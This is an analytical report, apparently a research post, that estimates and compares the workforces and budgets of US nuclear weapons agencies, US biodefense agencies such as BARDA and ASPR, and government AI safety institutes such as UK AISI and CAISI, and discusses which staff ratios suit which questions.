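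HHS's plan for a government shutdown would keep 4,891 people at CDC and a small sister agency for toxic substances, or 35.88 percent of their staff, which implies a combined workforce of about 13,600. Recent cuts at HHS may have made this figure too high, but it still shows how much the biodefense count depends on the definition used. If only 7 percent of the 13,600 worked on biodefense, they would outnumber the entire staff of ASPR, which accounts for just over 1 percent of HHS's 74,210 employees as of January 2026.

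The relevant part of NIH is the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), which funds research at universities and runs its own laboratories. It has no separate biodefense payroll, and its use of the term is now in doubt. CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that staff were told to remove "biodefense" and "pandemic preparedness" from the institute's web pages (*NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website*).

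The change may go beyond wording. In a letter published by Capitol Releases, members of Congress expressed concern about reports that NIAID was giving biodefense and pandemic preparedness a lower priority. They also asked about the future of the NIH laboratory at Fort Detrick, which had a safety stand-down in 2025 and then became part of NIAID's general in-house research division. A headcount based on labels would leave out a virologist there whose job was relabeled but otherwise unchanged, and would still count one who kept the same title but moved to different research.

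### Three possible totals

| Total | Who is in it | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | BARDA (268), Strategic National Stockpile (181), Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense (25) | 474 FTEs |
| Middle | All of ASPR (950 FTEs), USAMRIID (about 750 people in 2013) | about 1,700 |
| Broad | All of ASPR (950 FTEs), all of CDC (about 13,600 people), everyone at Fort Detrick (about 11,000 people) | about 25,600 |

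The middle and broad totals mix FTEs with headcounts and combine figures from different years, so they are rough even on their own terms.

The narrow total is the closest to a count of the people who manage medical countermeasures. It excludes ASPR's central offices, although BARDA needs their lawyers, accountants and recruiters. Allocating the 161 FTEs in operations and policy in proportion to each programme's staff would add nearly 100, for a total of about 570. Excluding the 25 who work on drug manufacturing would lower the total only slightly.

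The middle total is probably too low as a count of dedicated biodefense staff. It includes up to 476 FTEs at ASPR who work mostly on other things, such as the disaster medical teams, but leaves out NBACC, the NIH laboratory, the joint acquisition office, the Chemical Biological Center and the relevant part of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Together, these omitted organisations seem very likely to have more than 476 people on biological work, given that USAMRIID alone had about 750.

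The broad total is far too high for the institutions it covers because it includes everyone who works there, whether or not they work on biodefense. If one in ten people at CDC and Fort Detrick worked on biodefense, the total including all of ASPR would be about 3,400. If one in four did, it would be about 7,100. These shares are only illustrations, but a workforce of a few thousand seems more plausible than either 470 or 25,600. That estimate excludes the employees of BARDA's contractors.

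### Why there is no official total

The government budgets by agency and programme, and hardly any programme is purely for biodefense. For example, a test that distinguishes influenza from other infections is useful both in an ordinary winter and in a biological attack. Whether to count the person who supervises its development depends on the purpose of the count.

BARDA's staff count, the clearest of these figures, may soon no longer be published. The fiscal 2027 request would move most of ASPR's staff into a single budget line with 734 FTEs, and BARDA would no longer have its own staff number. ASPR still estimates BARDA's salaries and expenses, at about $106 million. The change may have good administrative reasons, but it would make it harder for outsiders to see whether BARDA was growing or shrinking.

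International declarations could in principle fill some of the gaps, including for other countries. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons, are supposed to report every year on their national biological defence research programmes, according to *How to submit* from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). The form asks for the number of staff at each biodefense facility, including contractors.

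In practice the reports are too patchy to be added together. In *BWC confidence-building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues point to incomplete returns and restricted access. Because the reports are about research and development, they are also a poor guide to how many staff buy or store vaccines. Some outside groups have tried to build on them. *BioWeapons Monitor 2012* (2012), from BWPP, a network of civil society organisations, covers eight countries, including the US, Britain, India and Brazil, which is too few, and too long ago, to provide a current world total.

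### The treaty's support unit

The convention's Implementation Support Unit in Geneva, which collects these declarations, has four regular staff positions. It had three until the treaty's members added one at their 2022 review conference, and its present mandate runs through 2027. Voluntary contributions from governments have also paid for some temporary staff in addition to these four.

People who think the world neglects biological weapons often cite the size of this unit. Its size illustrates how little the members spend on the treaty itself, but it is a poor measure of biodefense. The staff organise meetings, handle the declarations and help countries carry out their obligations, but they do not develop vaccines, investigate outbreaks or inspect laboratories. The unit could not start inspections just by hiring more people, because the members would first have to agree on a verification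 system, which the convention lacks.

The treaty's members are discussing whether to change this. CBW Events (2026), which follows chemical and biological weapons diplomacy, reports that a working group that met again in Geneva in August 2026 was considering compliance, verification, and the treaty's organisational and financial arrangements. A verification system would probably need many more than four people, though the number would depend on whether they only checked paperwork or also visited sites.

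## How many people work in government AI safety institutes?

Government AI safety institutes probably employ between 300 and 650 people worldwide. UK AISI employs 200 to 250 of them, including just over 100 technical staff. The UK figures come from the institute itself, but few other institutes publish a headcount, so much of the worldwide total is guesswork.

### UK AISI since 2023

UK AISI began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team that the British government set up in June 2023. The science department then had one full-time researcher, with three years of experience, working on the most advanced AI, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023). A written answer to Parliament later put the number of researchers at 14. The copy on Parallel Parliament, a site that republishes parliamentary questions, is undated, but it still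 refers to the taskforce, so the answer probably came before November 2023, when the taskforce became the institute.

The taskforce's chair, the tech investor Ian Hogarth, preferred to measure the team by its combined years of experience in frontier AI. The total rose from three years in June 2023 to 50 after 11 weeks and 150 by the end of October. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, reported 168 years and 23 technical researchers in February 2024, or about seven years each if both figures cover the same people. This shows that the institute was hiring experienced researchers, but it can't be used to compare the institute with NNSA or ASPR because neither counts its staff this way.

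Hogarth wanted 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of 2024. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) put the team at more than 30 in May, but the institute does not seem to have published a count for December. If the team grew at a constant rate from 30 in May 2024 to 100 in June 2026, it added about three people a month and had about 50 at the end of 2024, the bottom of Hogarth's range.

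The best figures for total staff come from two adverts for senior jobs. The AI Safety Institute's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations* (March 2026) gives a total of around 250, and the AI Security Institute's *Director AISI* (June 2026) gives approximately 200, with over 100 technical staff. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), published between the two adverts, gives roughly 100 employees.

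| Date | Number | Who is counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | Full-time frontier AI researchers | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Autumn 2023 (probably) | 14 | Researchers | Parallel Parliament |
| February 2024 | 23 | Technical researchers | Hogarth |
| May 2024 | More than 30 | Technical researchers | AI Security Institute |
| March 2026 | About 250 | All staff | AI Safety Institute |
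| May 2026 | Roughly 100 | "Employees" | The New York Times |
| June 2026 | About 200 | All staff | AI Security Institute |
| June 2026 | More than 100 | Technical staff | AI Security Institute |

### Is it 100, 200 or 250?

The newspaper's figure almost certainly covers only the technical staff. The AI Security Institute lists its policy, operations and strategy teams separately on its website, so the total must be well above 100.

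The difference between the two adverts is harder to explain. If staff numbers really fell from 250 to 200, the institute lost a fifth of its staff in about ten weeks, while it was looking for a director to lead its next phase of growth. More likely, one number includes vacant posts, contractors or people on loan from other employers, and the other does not.

The staff figure in the June 2026 advert may not be more recent than the one in the March advert, because both adverts contain old wording. The June advert describes the institute as having become a leader in its field in less than two years, although it was by then more than two and a half years old. The March advert uses a name that the institute gave up in February 2025. The best estimate these documents support is a range of 200 to 250 people.

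In March 2026 the government received a parliamentary question about what it was doing to strengthen the institute's capacity and resources. The minister's reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), described partnerships with other countries and gave no staff number.

Just over 100 technical staff would make up about half of a workforce of 200, or about 40 percent of a workforce of 250. The rest of the staff work on policy, national security, delivery and operations. The operations team handles recruitment, personnel, finance, offices, computing and security. That team includes security engineers, but it is unclear whether the institute counts them as technical staff.

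Many of the specialists may also be there for only a few years. British civil service jobs normally require an open competition, but the institute persuaded the regulator, the Civil Service Commission, to let it recruit some specialists without one. *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (Civil Service Commission, 2026) explains that top AI researchers are used to starting a job about a week after applying. The Commission first approved a small number of these appointments and later allowed more.

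Some of these appointments are public. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) includes a head of testing whom the institute appointed for 24 months in April 2025. But the Commission publishes only the more senior appointments and omits people whose names are confidential, so adding up its lists would not give the institute's size. The lists do show that some of the institute's senior staff have contracts that will end in 2027 unless the government renews or replaces them.

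### What the budget says about staff

UK AISI's budget of £66 million a year comes to £330,000 per person if it has 200 staff, or £264,000 if it has 250. Staff other than senior leaders can earn up to £145,000, according to The New York Times, and the June advert lists an employer pension contribution of about 29 percent. Even if all 200 people earned that maximum, their pay and pensions would cost about £37 million. The remaining £29 million would have to go to payroll taxes, computing, grants and other costs.

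One of the institute's grant programmes, the Alignment Project, funds research on making AI systems behave as intended. It has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 teams around the world. If each team had only two people, they would total at least 120, about as many as the institute's own technical staff. However, they may work on the research part time, and some of the money may come from other funders.

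The New York Times also reported that the institute had £360 million in government backing. That is about five and a half times its present annual budget, so it can't be a yearly figure.

In October 2026 the government promised the institute an additional £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The effect on staff depends on how long the money has to last and what the institute spends it on. Over three years, it would support another 120 to 150 people at the present level of spending per person, but none if it all went on computing.

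### After the science department closed

When the government disbanded the science department in July 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that the AI Security Institute would move to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Saran reported that one peer, Lionel Tarassenko, worried about lost momentum and said such a reorganisation takes 12 months. By November the institute described itself on its government page as part of the Cabinet Office, so the move seems to have gone ahead.

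The institute does not appear to have published a staff count since then. It was still testing new models in October, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), and deep cuts are unlikely because it has been promised extra money. But the figure of 200 to 250 is for the institute before the move, and some staff may have left or changed jobs within government.

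### The US centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, does not seem to publish a headcount. A figure of 20 to 30 people circulates online, but it looks like a guess.

CAISI's budget provides a rough check on its headcount. The New York Times reported that the centre would receive about $10 million in 2026. At the average cost of an NNSA federal employee, $246,000, that would pay for about 40 people, with nothing left for computers or travel. UK AISI's budget is about $350,000 to $440,000 per person, and at that ratio CAISI would have 23 to 28 people.

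An estimate of 20 to 40 people therefore seems reasonable, and the number online may well be right even if nobody counted. The true number could be higher if other agencies lend staff to CAISI and keep paying their salaries.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has said that CAISI needs nearly $100 million a year, slightly more than UK AISI's £66 million (about $88 million). At UK AISI's spending per person, that would support roughly 230 to 280 people, making CAISI about the same size as UK AISI.

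### Other countries

The European Commission says its AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025. Only some of them do the work of a safety institute, because the office also enforces the EU's AI law, funds research and encourages companies to use AI. The office opened in 2024 with five units, one of them for AI safety. An even split would put about 25 people in that unit, but the real number could easily be half or double that.

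Elsewhere, it is often unclear whom a headcount should include. Singapore gave the role to an existing university centre. France's institute coordinates the work of existing agencies and laboratories, and India and China rely on networks of research organisations. About ten people might organise such a network, but its member organisations could employ thousands, most of whom would do nothing related to AI safety.

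In the table, a dash means that there is no count solid enough to use.

| Country or bloc | Body | Staff | Date and unit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | AI Security Institute | 200 to 250 | March to June 2026, all staff | AI Security Institute, AI Safety Institute |
| United States | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | – | | |
| European Union | AI Office, all units | More than 125 | 2025, all staff | European Commission |
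| European Union | AI Office, safety unit | – | | |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute, inside a government technology agency | – | | |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute, inside a state research institute | – | | |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute, at a university centre | – | | |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | – | | |
| France | Joint institute of existing agencies and laboratories | – | | |
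| India | Network of research institutions | – | | |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute, opened in 2026 | – | | |
| China | Network of existing institutions | – | | |

The number of institutes is a poor guide to the number of staff. Ilott and Leung, in *Our First Year*, counted ten institutes or equivalents in an international network in November 2024. Australia was already a member but did not open its own institute until 2026. A government can join by sending a few officials to meetings, and it may hire testers later or not at all.

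### A world total

To estimate the world total, we have to assume a staff size for the eight countries without a count. Between 10 and 40 people each seems fair. An institute with fewer than 10 could hardly do more than follow other people's research. We chose 40 as the upper limit because the US, home to most of the leading AI companies, probably has no more than about 40 people at CAISI.

| Part of the total | Low | High |
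|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | 200 | 250 |
| CAISI, estimated from its budget | 20 | 40 |
| EU AI Office, safety unit only | 12 | 50 |
| Eight other countries, 10 to 40 people each | 80 | 320 |
| Total | 312 | 660 |

The total is roughly 300 to 650 people, and about half of the high figure comes from the assumption about the eight countries. Including the whole EU AI Office would raise the range to about 425–735. The total could be higher still if China, for example, has a large team that it does not advertise. UK AISI says it has the world's largest government technical team for AI safety and security, but it may not know how many people other governments employ on secret work.

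A common estimate is that governments worldwide employ 100 to 200 AI safety staff, which was probably about right in 2024. UK AISI had just over 30 technical researchers that May. If researchers made up 40 to 50 percent of its staff, as they do now, it had 60 to 75 people. By December it may have had about 50 technical staff and 100 to 125 people in all. Most of the other institutes were new or did not exist yet.

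The figure of one to two hundred is now too low for total staff, because UK AISI alone has about 200 people. It might still hold for technical staff. If half the staff at every institute were technical, there would be about 155 to 330 technical staff worldwide, and only the lower part of that range would match the figure.

### People who work on AI risk elsewhere in government

The institutes employ only some of the officials who work on dangerous AI. In November 2024 the US government set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce to bring together specialists from different agencies to test AI models for risks in fields such as nuclear security, biology and cybersecurity. CAISI's predecessor chaired it. The first members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and from the National Institutes of Health. They included the National Security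 Agency, which collects electronic intelligence, and ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories.

CAISI could not do all of this with 40 people. Testing whether a model reveals nuclear secrets requires someone who knows those secrets and has permission to discuss them. Such people already work at the weapons laboratories, and borrowing them for a few weeks makes more sense than hiring them permanently.

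This makes the workforce hard to measure. TRAINS is a group of agencies and has no large payroll of its own. A physicist at Los Alamos who spends a month of the year on AI tests is still a Los Alamos employee, already included in the 60,000 people in the nuclear complex. Adding that physicist to the AI total would count the same person twice. A count of full-time equivalents would add only one-twelfth of a person to the AI total, but it would require someone to have recorded the hours.

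If each of the ten laboratories had just five people working full time on AI risk, those 50 people would outnumber CAISI's probable maximum staff. No public evidence supports the figure of five, but teams even that small would make a count of CAISI's staff alone a large underestimate of the American total.

Britain also has related teams outside UK AISI, whose staff belong in the institute's headcount only if they are on loan to it. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, is working with UK AISI on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which carry out complex tasks with little human supervision. UK AISI also works with the Laboratory for AI Security Research, according to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025). A separate AI Taskforce, led by a senior official who used to run the institute, now works for the prime minister, according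 to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

Some of the work could also fit under more than one heading. The British government has used AI to find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in its own computer systems. The Cabinet Office presents this as protection against AI risks, but the people who do it might call it cybersecurity. The government also plans to spend £100 million on a national AI Biosecurity Lab, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Its staff could reasonably count as biodefense workers, AI safety workers, or both.

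Another part of the workforce is secret. UK AISI recruits from British intelligence agencies, and its interim director in early 2026 had been the chief AI officer of GCHQ, the electronic intelligence agency. GCHQ very likely still has its own staff working on AI safety. But intelligence agencies rarely reveal how many people they assign to a particular threat, so outsiders can't tell whether there are ten such people or several hundred.

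## How do the ratios change when like is compared with like?

If we count everyone at UK AISI instead of only its technical staff, the US nuclear complex has 240 to 300 people for each person at the institute, rather than 600. If we also leave out the nuclear workers who build and maintain warheads, the ratio falls to between 12 and 30. But it rises above 1,300 if we compare the nuclear complex with the American AI centre instead of the British one.

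### Changing the divisor

The usual ratios all use UK AISI's technical staff, roughly 100 people, as the denominator. The nuclear complex has 60,000 contractor employees, which gives a ratio of 600. The ratio is 18 for NNSA's federal staff, 9.5 for ASPR and 2.7 for BARDA.

These results are upper limits because they assume the institute has 100 technical staff, and the British science department said in its annual report for 2025–26 that the number had grown to over 100 (DSIT, 2026). With 120 staff, the first ratio would be 500 instead of 600.

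A bigger problem is that the 60,000 includes guards, welders and accountants, while the 100 excludes UK AISI's recruiters, policy staff and managers. The table therefore recalculates the ratio using all 200 to 250 of the institute's staff, and then using the estimated 300 to 650 people at AI safety institutes worldwide.

| US workforce, fiscal 2026 | Size | Per UK AISI technical employee | Per UK AISI employee | Per AI institute employee worldwide |
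|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear complex, contractors | 60,000 people | 600 | 240–300 | 92–200 |
| NNSA, federal staff | 1,846 FTEs | 18 | 7–9 | 3–6 |
| ASPR | 950 FTEs | 9.5 | 4–5 | 1.5–3 |
| BARDA | 268 FTEs | 2.7 | 1.1–1.3 | 0.4–0.9 |

The last column is also flawed, because it compares one country's nuclear and biodefense staff with the whole world's AI testers. A fair comparison would add the nuclear workers of Russia, China, France and the other nuclear-armed states, which would raise the ratio in the top row again.

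We could also compare UK AISI's 100 technical employees with only the people in the nuclear complex who do similar work, of whom there are perhaps 13,000 to 20,000. That gives 130 to 200 nuclear workers for each technical employee at the institute. This ratio is lower than the one for all staff because technical people make up a larger share of the institute than of the nuclear complex.

The ratios for federal staff compare the same type of employer but not the same type of work. BARDA and NNSA's federal staff both mainly oversee contractors, so BARDA is a better match for them than UK AISI is. NNSA has about seven times as many federal staff as BARDA.

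The ratio of nuclear weapons workers to biodefense workers depends just as much on definitions. There are 63 nuclear workers for each FTE at ASPR, but 35 if we add the Army's infectious disease laboratory. If 10% to 25% of people at CDC and Fort Detrick worked on biodefense, there would be 8 to 18 nuclear workers for each biodefense worker. Those percentages are invented, but this last estimate probably comes closest to comparing whole fields.

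### Nuclear staff who work on prevention

Most of the 60,000 work on the US arsenal. We can estimate how many try to stop other states and terrorists from getting nuclear weapons by assuming that staff numbers are proportional to budgets. The Department of Energy lists $2.367 billion for nonproliferation and counterterrorism in fiscal 2026, out of $25.404 billion for all of NNSA.

$2.367 billion ÷ $25.404 billion = 9.3 percent

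9.3 percent × 60,000 = about 5,600 people

That is 56 for each technical employee at UK AISI, or 22 to 28 for each employee of any kind.

The result is near the top of the earlier range of 3,000 to 6,000. The lower end of that range is based only on the money that goes to the eight main sites.

Excluding construction spending raises that lower end considerably. If all of the $8.8 billion requested for modernising weapons production in 2027 goes on buildings and equipment at the eight sites, nonproliferation makes up nearly 9 percent of their remaining money, which corresponds to about 5,300 people. The full range is 12 to 30 people for each employee at UK AISI.

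Budget share is a poor guide to how staff numbers change from one year to the next. Under the 2027 request, the nonproliferation account would grow by 1 percent, but its share of NNSA's budget would fall to 7.3 percent because the weapons budget would grow much faster. Assigning staff in proportion to that share would give about 4,400 people, an apparent loss of 1,200 even if nobody left.

The timing of the money matters too. According to the Congressional Research Service, NNSA's programme for securing nuclear material abroad would get less in 2027 because, the agency says, it is still using extra funds from 2026. The same programme is trying to eliminate US blood irradiators that contain caesium chloride, a radioactive material that could be used in a dirty bomb. Bills in both chambers would let NNSA pay the full cost of replacing them, which would fund hospital equipment rather than jobs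 at Los Alamos.

Staff numbers can also fall while funding stays level. At a Senate hearing in April 2026, some senators asked about cuts to the nonproliferation staff, but the Congressional Research Service gives no figure for the cuts.

Even the nonproliferation account pays for some work besides prevention. Some of its staff review export applications, develop ways to verify treaties, or work on monitoring Iran's nuclear capabilities. Others support negotiations on civil nuclear cooperation or the production of a more highly enriched fuel for reactors. Their work may help limit the spread of weapons, but it also serves the nuclear power industry.

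### Does building warheads reduce the danger?

Whether to count the other 54,000 or so people depends on a much older argument about nuclear deterrence.

Supporters of deterrence believe that nuclear weapons prevent major wars, because no government will start a war that could destroy its own country. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz was the best-known defender of this view. Supporters point out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 and that the US and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly on a large scale. They also argue that American protection gives allies such as Japan and South Korea less reason to build nuclear weapons of their own. On this view, maintaining US warheads helps prevent war, because an enemy who doubted that they worked might be more willing to risk one.

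Disarmament advocates reply that the same weapons make a catastrophe possible. Scott Sagan, who debated Waltz for years, argued that the military organisations that handle nuclear weapons are too prone to accidents and errors for deterrence to be safe. In 1983, for example, a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Advocates also argue that new American warheads encourage Russia and China to build more.

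A small annual risk adds up over time. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 percent each year, the chance of at least one within 50 years would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 percent. The 1 percent is only illustrative, since nobody knows the true figure. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 could reflect a low risk, or a moderate risk and good luck.

The main disagreement is about what would happen without nuclear weapons. If great powers would otherwise fight another world war every few decades, it might still be better to accept a fairly high risk of nuclear war. If trade, diplomacy and conventional forces would keep the peace anyway, the weapons add danger without preventing much.

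Someone can also accept deterrence but doubt that the US needs more warhead production. NNSA is already working towards making 80 plutonium pits a year, and a House committee's bill would require at least 180 a year by 2050. A person who thinks a smaller arsenal would deter just as well might count the people who keep existing warheads reliable, but not those who expand the factories.

A supporter of deterrence would say that all 60,000 people reduce catastrophic risk, which is 240 to 300 times UK AISI's staff. A disarmament advocate would say that only the 3,000 to 6,000 who work on nonproliferation and counterterrorism clearly do. On that view, warhead builders are the counterpart of the engineers who develop powerful models at AI companies, whom nobody includes in UK AISI's headcount.

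Both sides might also agree to count the guards, since someone has to keep the weapons from being stolen as long as they exist. The complex has more than 2,200 guards, and adding them gives 5,200 to 8,200 people, or about 21 to 41 for each UK AISI employee. Dismantlement is harder to classify because it takes warheads apart but, according to the Department of Energy, also recovers components and materials for existing weapons programmes.

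The lower range is the safer choice for comparing efforts to reduce risk, because it doesn't depend on whether deterrence works. But it leaves out people whose work may matter a great deal if deterrence does work.

### Money per employee

Dividing NNSA's whole 2026 budget by 60,000 gives $423,000 per person. Excluding naval reactors and counting federal staff in the workforce lowers the figure to about $376,000. The eight sites receive about $18.1 billion, or $301,000 per contractor employee. So $0.3 million to $0.4 million per person is a fair range for the complex.

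| Organisation | Annual budget | Staff counted | Budget per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear complex, without naval reactors | $23.3 billion | 61,846 | $0.38 million |
| The same budget, federal staff only | $23.3 billion | 1,846 | $12.6 million |
| BARDA, including Project BioShield | $1.9 billion | 268 | $7.1 million |
| UK AISI, technical staff only | £66 million | 100 | £0.66 million |
| UK AISI, all staff | £66 million | 200–250 | £0.26–0.33 million |

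If we count only federal staff in both cases, the nuclear complex has $12.6 million per person, which is more than BARDA has. BARDA appears to have about 19 times as much money per person as the nuclear complex when its purchasing office is compared with a nuclear workforce that includes the people who do the purchased work.

UK AISI's figures also depend on whom we count. Most of the £0.66 million per technical employee isn't pay. The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* advert, which closed in September 2026, offers researchers and engineers between £65,000 and £145,000. Only part of that pay is base salary, and the employer adds a pension contribution of about 29 percent of that part. With the pension, a technical employee costs roughly £77,000 to £167,000 before payroll tax, or 12 to 25 percent of the £0.66 million.

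When we count all staff, UK AISI's budget is about $350,000 to $440,000 per person, close to the nuclear complex's figure. The similarity is probably a coincidence, since NNSA spends its money on plutonium facilities and UK AISI spends its on computing and outside research.

### BARDA's hidden workforce

We can also use BARDA's funding to roughly estimate how many people its contractors employ on its projects. ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* sets aside $105.7 million of BARDA's 2026 budget for federal salaries and expenses. That leaves about $944 million for programmes, and Project BioShield adds $850 million, for a total of $1.79 billion.

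We convert this into worker-years at a round $400,000 a year for each worker, because BARDA's salaries and expenses come to $394,000 per FTE.

$1.79 billion ÷ $400,000 = about 4,500 worker-years

Adding BARDA's own staff brings the total to a little under 4,800, or about 19 to 24 people for each UK AISI employee. Nuclear workers would then outnumber this larger BARDA workforce by about 13 to 1, rather than the 224 to 1 for FTEs on BARDA's payroll.

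The true number could easily be 50% lower or higher. At $300,000 per worker-year, about what the eight nuclear sites receive per contractor employee, the estimate would be 6,000 worker-years. But the price of a vaccine also covers raw materials, factory equipment and profit. If half of the money paid for labour, the first estimate would fall to about 2,250. Some of the money will pay for work in later years.

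This estimate is also hard to compare with the 60,000, because the nuclear count omits NNSA's suppliers and construction crews. If we converted all three organisations' budgets to workers in the same way, the cost per worker would cancel out and leave only the ratio of their budgets. The nuclear complex, without naval reactors, has about 12 times BARDA's budget and 260 times UK AISI's. These ratios are a more reliable comparison of resources than estimated worker-years.

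### The same country on both sides

The popular comparison sets American nuclear workers against British AI researchers, so the two sides reflect the priorities of different governments.

The American counterpart is CAISI. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), it has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its staff have recently been reporting informally to the White House. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), another version of the same news agency story, calls the centre "tiny".

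*Budget updates and discussion* (2026), from CAISI's parent agency, NIST, puts the centre's funding at $11.0 million, above the $10 million reported earlier. This raises the upper estimate of its staff from 40 to about 45. If CAISI has 20 to 45 people, then for each of them there are 1,300 to 3,000 US nuclear workers, 21 to 48 ASPR FTEs and 6 to 13 BARDA FTEs.

This gap could soon narrow. NIST plans to raise CAISI's funding to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027. Depending on how much is spent on computing and other costs, that could support about 65 to 115 people, and the nuclear ratio would fall to between 520 and 920. These estimates assume that Congress provides the money and that CAISI can find the staff.

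For Britain, the nuclear figure should come from the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which designs, makes and maintains the country's warheads and employs several thousand people. Each 1,000 employees adds four or five to the ratio of its staff to UK AISI's total staff, so a workforce of 10,000, a round number for illustration, would give a ratio of 40 to 50. Britain also buys some warhead parts from the US, so the American count already includes a few of the people who support Britain's arsenal.

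The ratios differ between the countries because the US has both a far larger nuclear complex than Britain and a much smaller AI testing centre. Comparing the US nuclear complex with UK AISI therefore understates the gap within the US and almost certainly overstates the gap within Britain.

These comparisons leave out the AI testers at other agencies, including the US weapons laboratories. If 50 people there worked full time on AI risk, adding them to CAISI's staff would lower the American ratio to between about 630 and 860.

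### The same age

UK AISI was less than three years old when it reported having 100 technical staff, while American nuclear weapons work goes back to the 1940s. A young organisation may be small only because it has had little time to hire.

That doesn't explain the gap with nuclear weapons. The Manhattan Project began in 1942 and employed more than 100,000 people within about two years. It was a wartime project that had to build whole factories, so it is a poor model for an AI institute, but it shows that a government can assemble a huge workforce quickly if it wants to.

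Age doesn't explain the gap between the two AI centres either, since Britain and the US both announced theirs in November 2023. The British one now has roughly four to 12 times as many staff.

Organisations that check or prepare for dangers are a better comparison than a bomb project. One is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It was founded in 1957 but did not carry out its first inspection until 1962. UK AISI tested more than 30 advanced models within three years of its founding, according to DSIT. The IAEA had to wait for governments to agree to inspections, whereas AI companies gave UK AISI access voluntarily.

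The safety regulators at the US Atomic Energy Commission are harder to match because there is more than one reasonable starting date. The commission took over the nuclear programme in 1947 but began licensing private reactors only after a new law in 1954. In 1950 it mostly oversaw the government's own reactors. A count from 1957, when the commission was a young regulator of private industry, is a better match for UK AISI, although UK AISI doesn't license anything.

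BARDA was created in December 2006, so the fair comparison would be with its staff at the end of 2009, but ASPR's current budget only gives staff numbers from fiscal 2025 onwards. If BARDA had added the same number of people every year, it would have had about 40 FTEs after three years, far fewer than UK AISI. Agencies often hire fastest at the start, though, so the true figure may well have been higher.

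UK AISI and BARDA are close in size even without an adjustment for age. UK AISI would need 18 to 68 more people to match BARDA's current 268. At its average rate of growth since November 2023, that would take less than a year, although its move to the Cabinet Office may have slowed hiring.

### Which ratio to use

The ratio of 600 to 1 is arithmetically correct, but it is the right ratio for few questions. The table gives a better one for each of several questions people may have.

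| Question | Ratio to use | Value |
|---|---|---|
| How much larger is the US nuclear workforce than UK AISI? | All contractor staff to all UK AISI staff | 240–300 |
| How do their scientific and engineering workforces compare? | Comparable technical staff on both sides | 130–200 |
| How many people work on preventing nuclear proliferation and terrorism, per UK AISI employee? | Nonproliferation and counterterrorism staff to all UK AISI staff | 12–30 |
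| How does the US staff its own nuclear weapons and AI testing? | Nuclear complex to CAISI | 1,300–3,000 |
| How do the federal offices that oversee nuclear and biodefense contractors compare? | NNSA federal staff to BARDA | 7 |
| How large is the US nuclear effort next to BARDA, with BARDA's contractors included? | Nuclear complex to BARDA's staff and estimated worker-years | 10–13, or more if less of the money pays for labour |
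| How do the resources of the nuclear complex and UK AISI compare? | Annual budgets, without naval reactors | 260 |

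## What can each workforce do, and what happened when it grew or shrank?

The US nuclear complex works with materials and buildings that the government owns, so its staff can carry out most decisions themselves. BARDA's staff can offer companies large sums of money but rely on them to do the work. UK AISI's testers examine models that belong to companies, which can refuse access. These differences probably matter more than the number of employees. When staff numbers changed in recent years, other things usually changed too, so only a few cases show much about what the staff contributed.

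### What stands behind the staff

| Organisation | Annual budget | Where the work happens | Power over others | Access to what it works on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear complex | $25.4 billion (all of NNSA) | Eight government-owned sites | Directs its contractors | Complete |
| BARDA | $1.9 billion, with Project BioShield | Companies' laboratories and factories | Sets conditions in contracts | Whatever the contracts provide for |
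| UK AISI | £66 million | Its own offices, with public supercomputers | None over AI companies | Unreleased models by agreement |
| CAISI | $10 million to $11 million | Its own offices and other agencies | None over AI companies | Unreleased models by agreement |

The nuclear complex has the most direct control, because the government owns the plutonium, the buildings and the warheads, and can replace a contractor that performs badly. But the staff depend heavily on their equipment, and hiring more physicists would not make up for a broken reactor. NNSA maintains the warheads without test explosions, so its scientists need rare machines, such as a research reactor at Sandia and the fusion lasers at Livermore, to study how weapons and their parts behave. In July 2026 GAO reported that many of these facilities are decades old and that NNSA has identified 46 investments in them for the next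 20 years.

NNSA has a clearer idea of the facilities it needs than of the scientific staff it needs. It has told GAO that it will finish analyzing its scientific workforce by the end of 2027, more than three years after it finished its facilities plan.

BARDA's main power is its budget. It can attach conditions to its funding, but it can't force a company to develop a product. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can require manufacturers to fill its orders before anyone else's, and the health secretary can protect the makers of countermeasures from most lawsuits. These powers are much more useful when a product already exists than against a disease that has no vaccine, which is why BARDA funds development years in advance.

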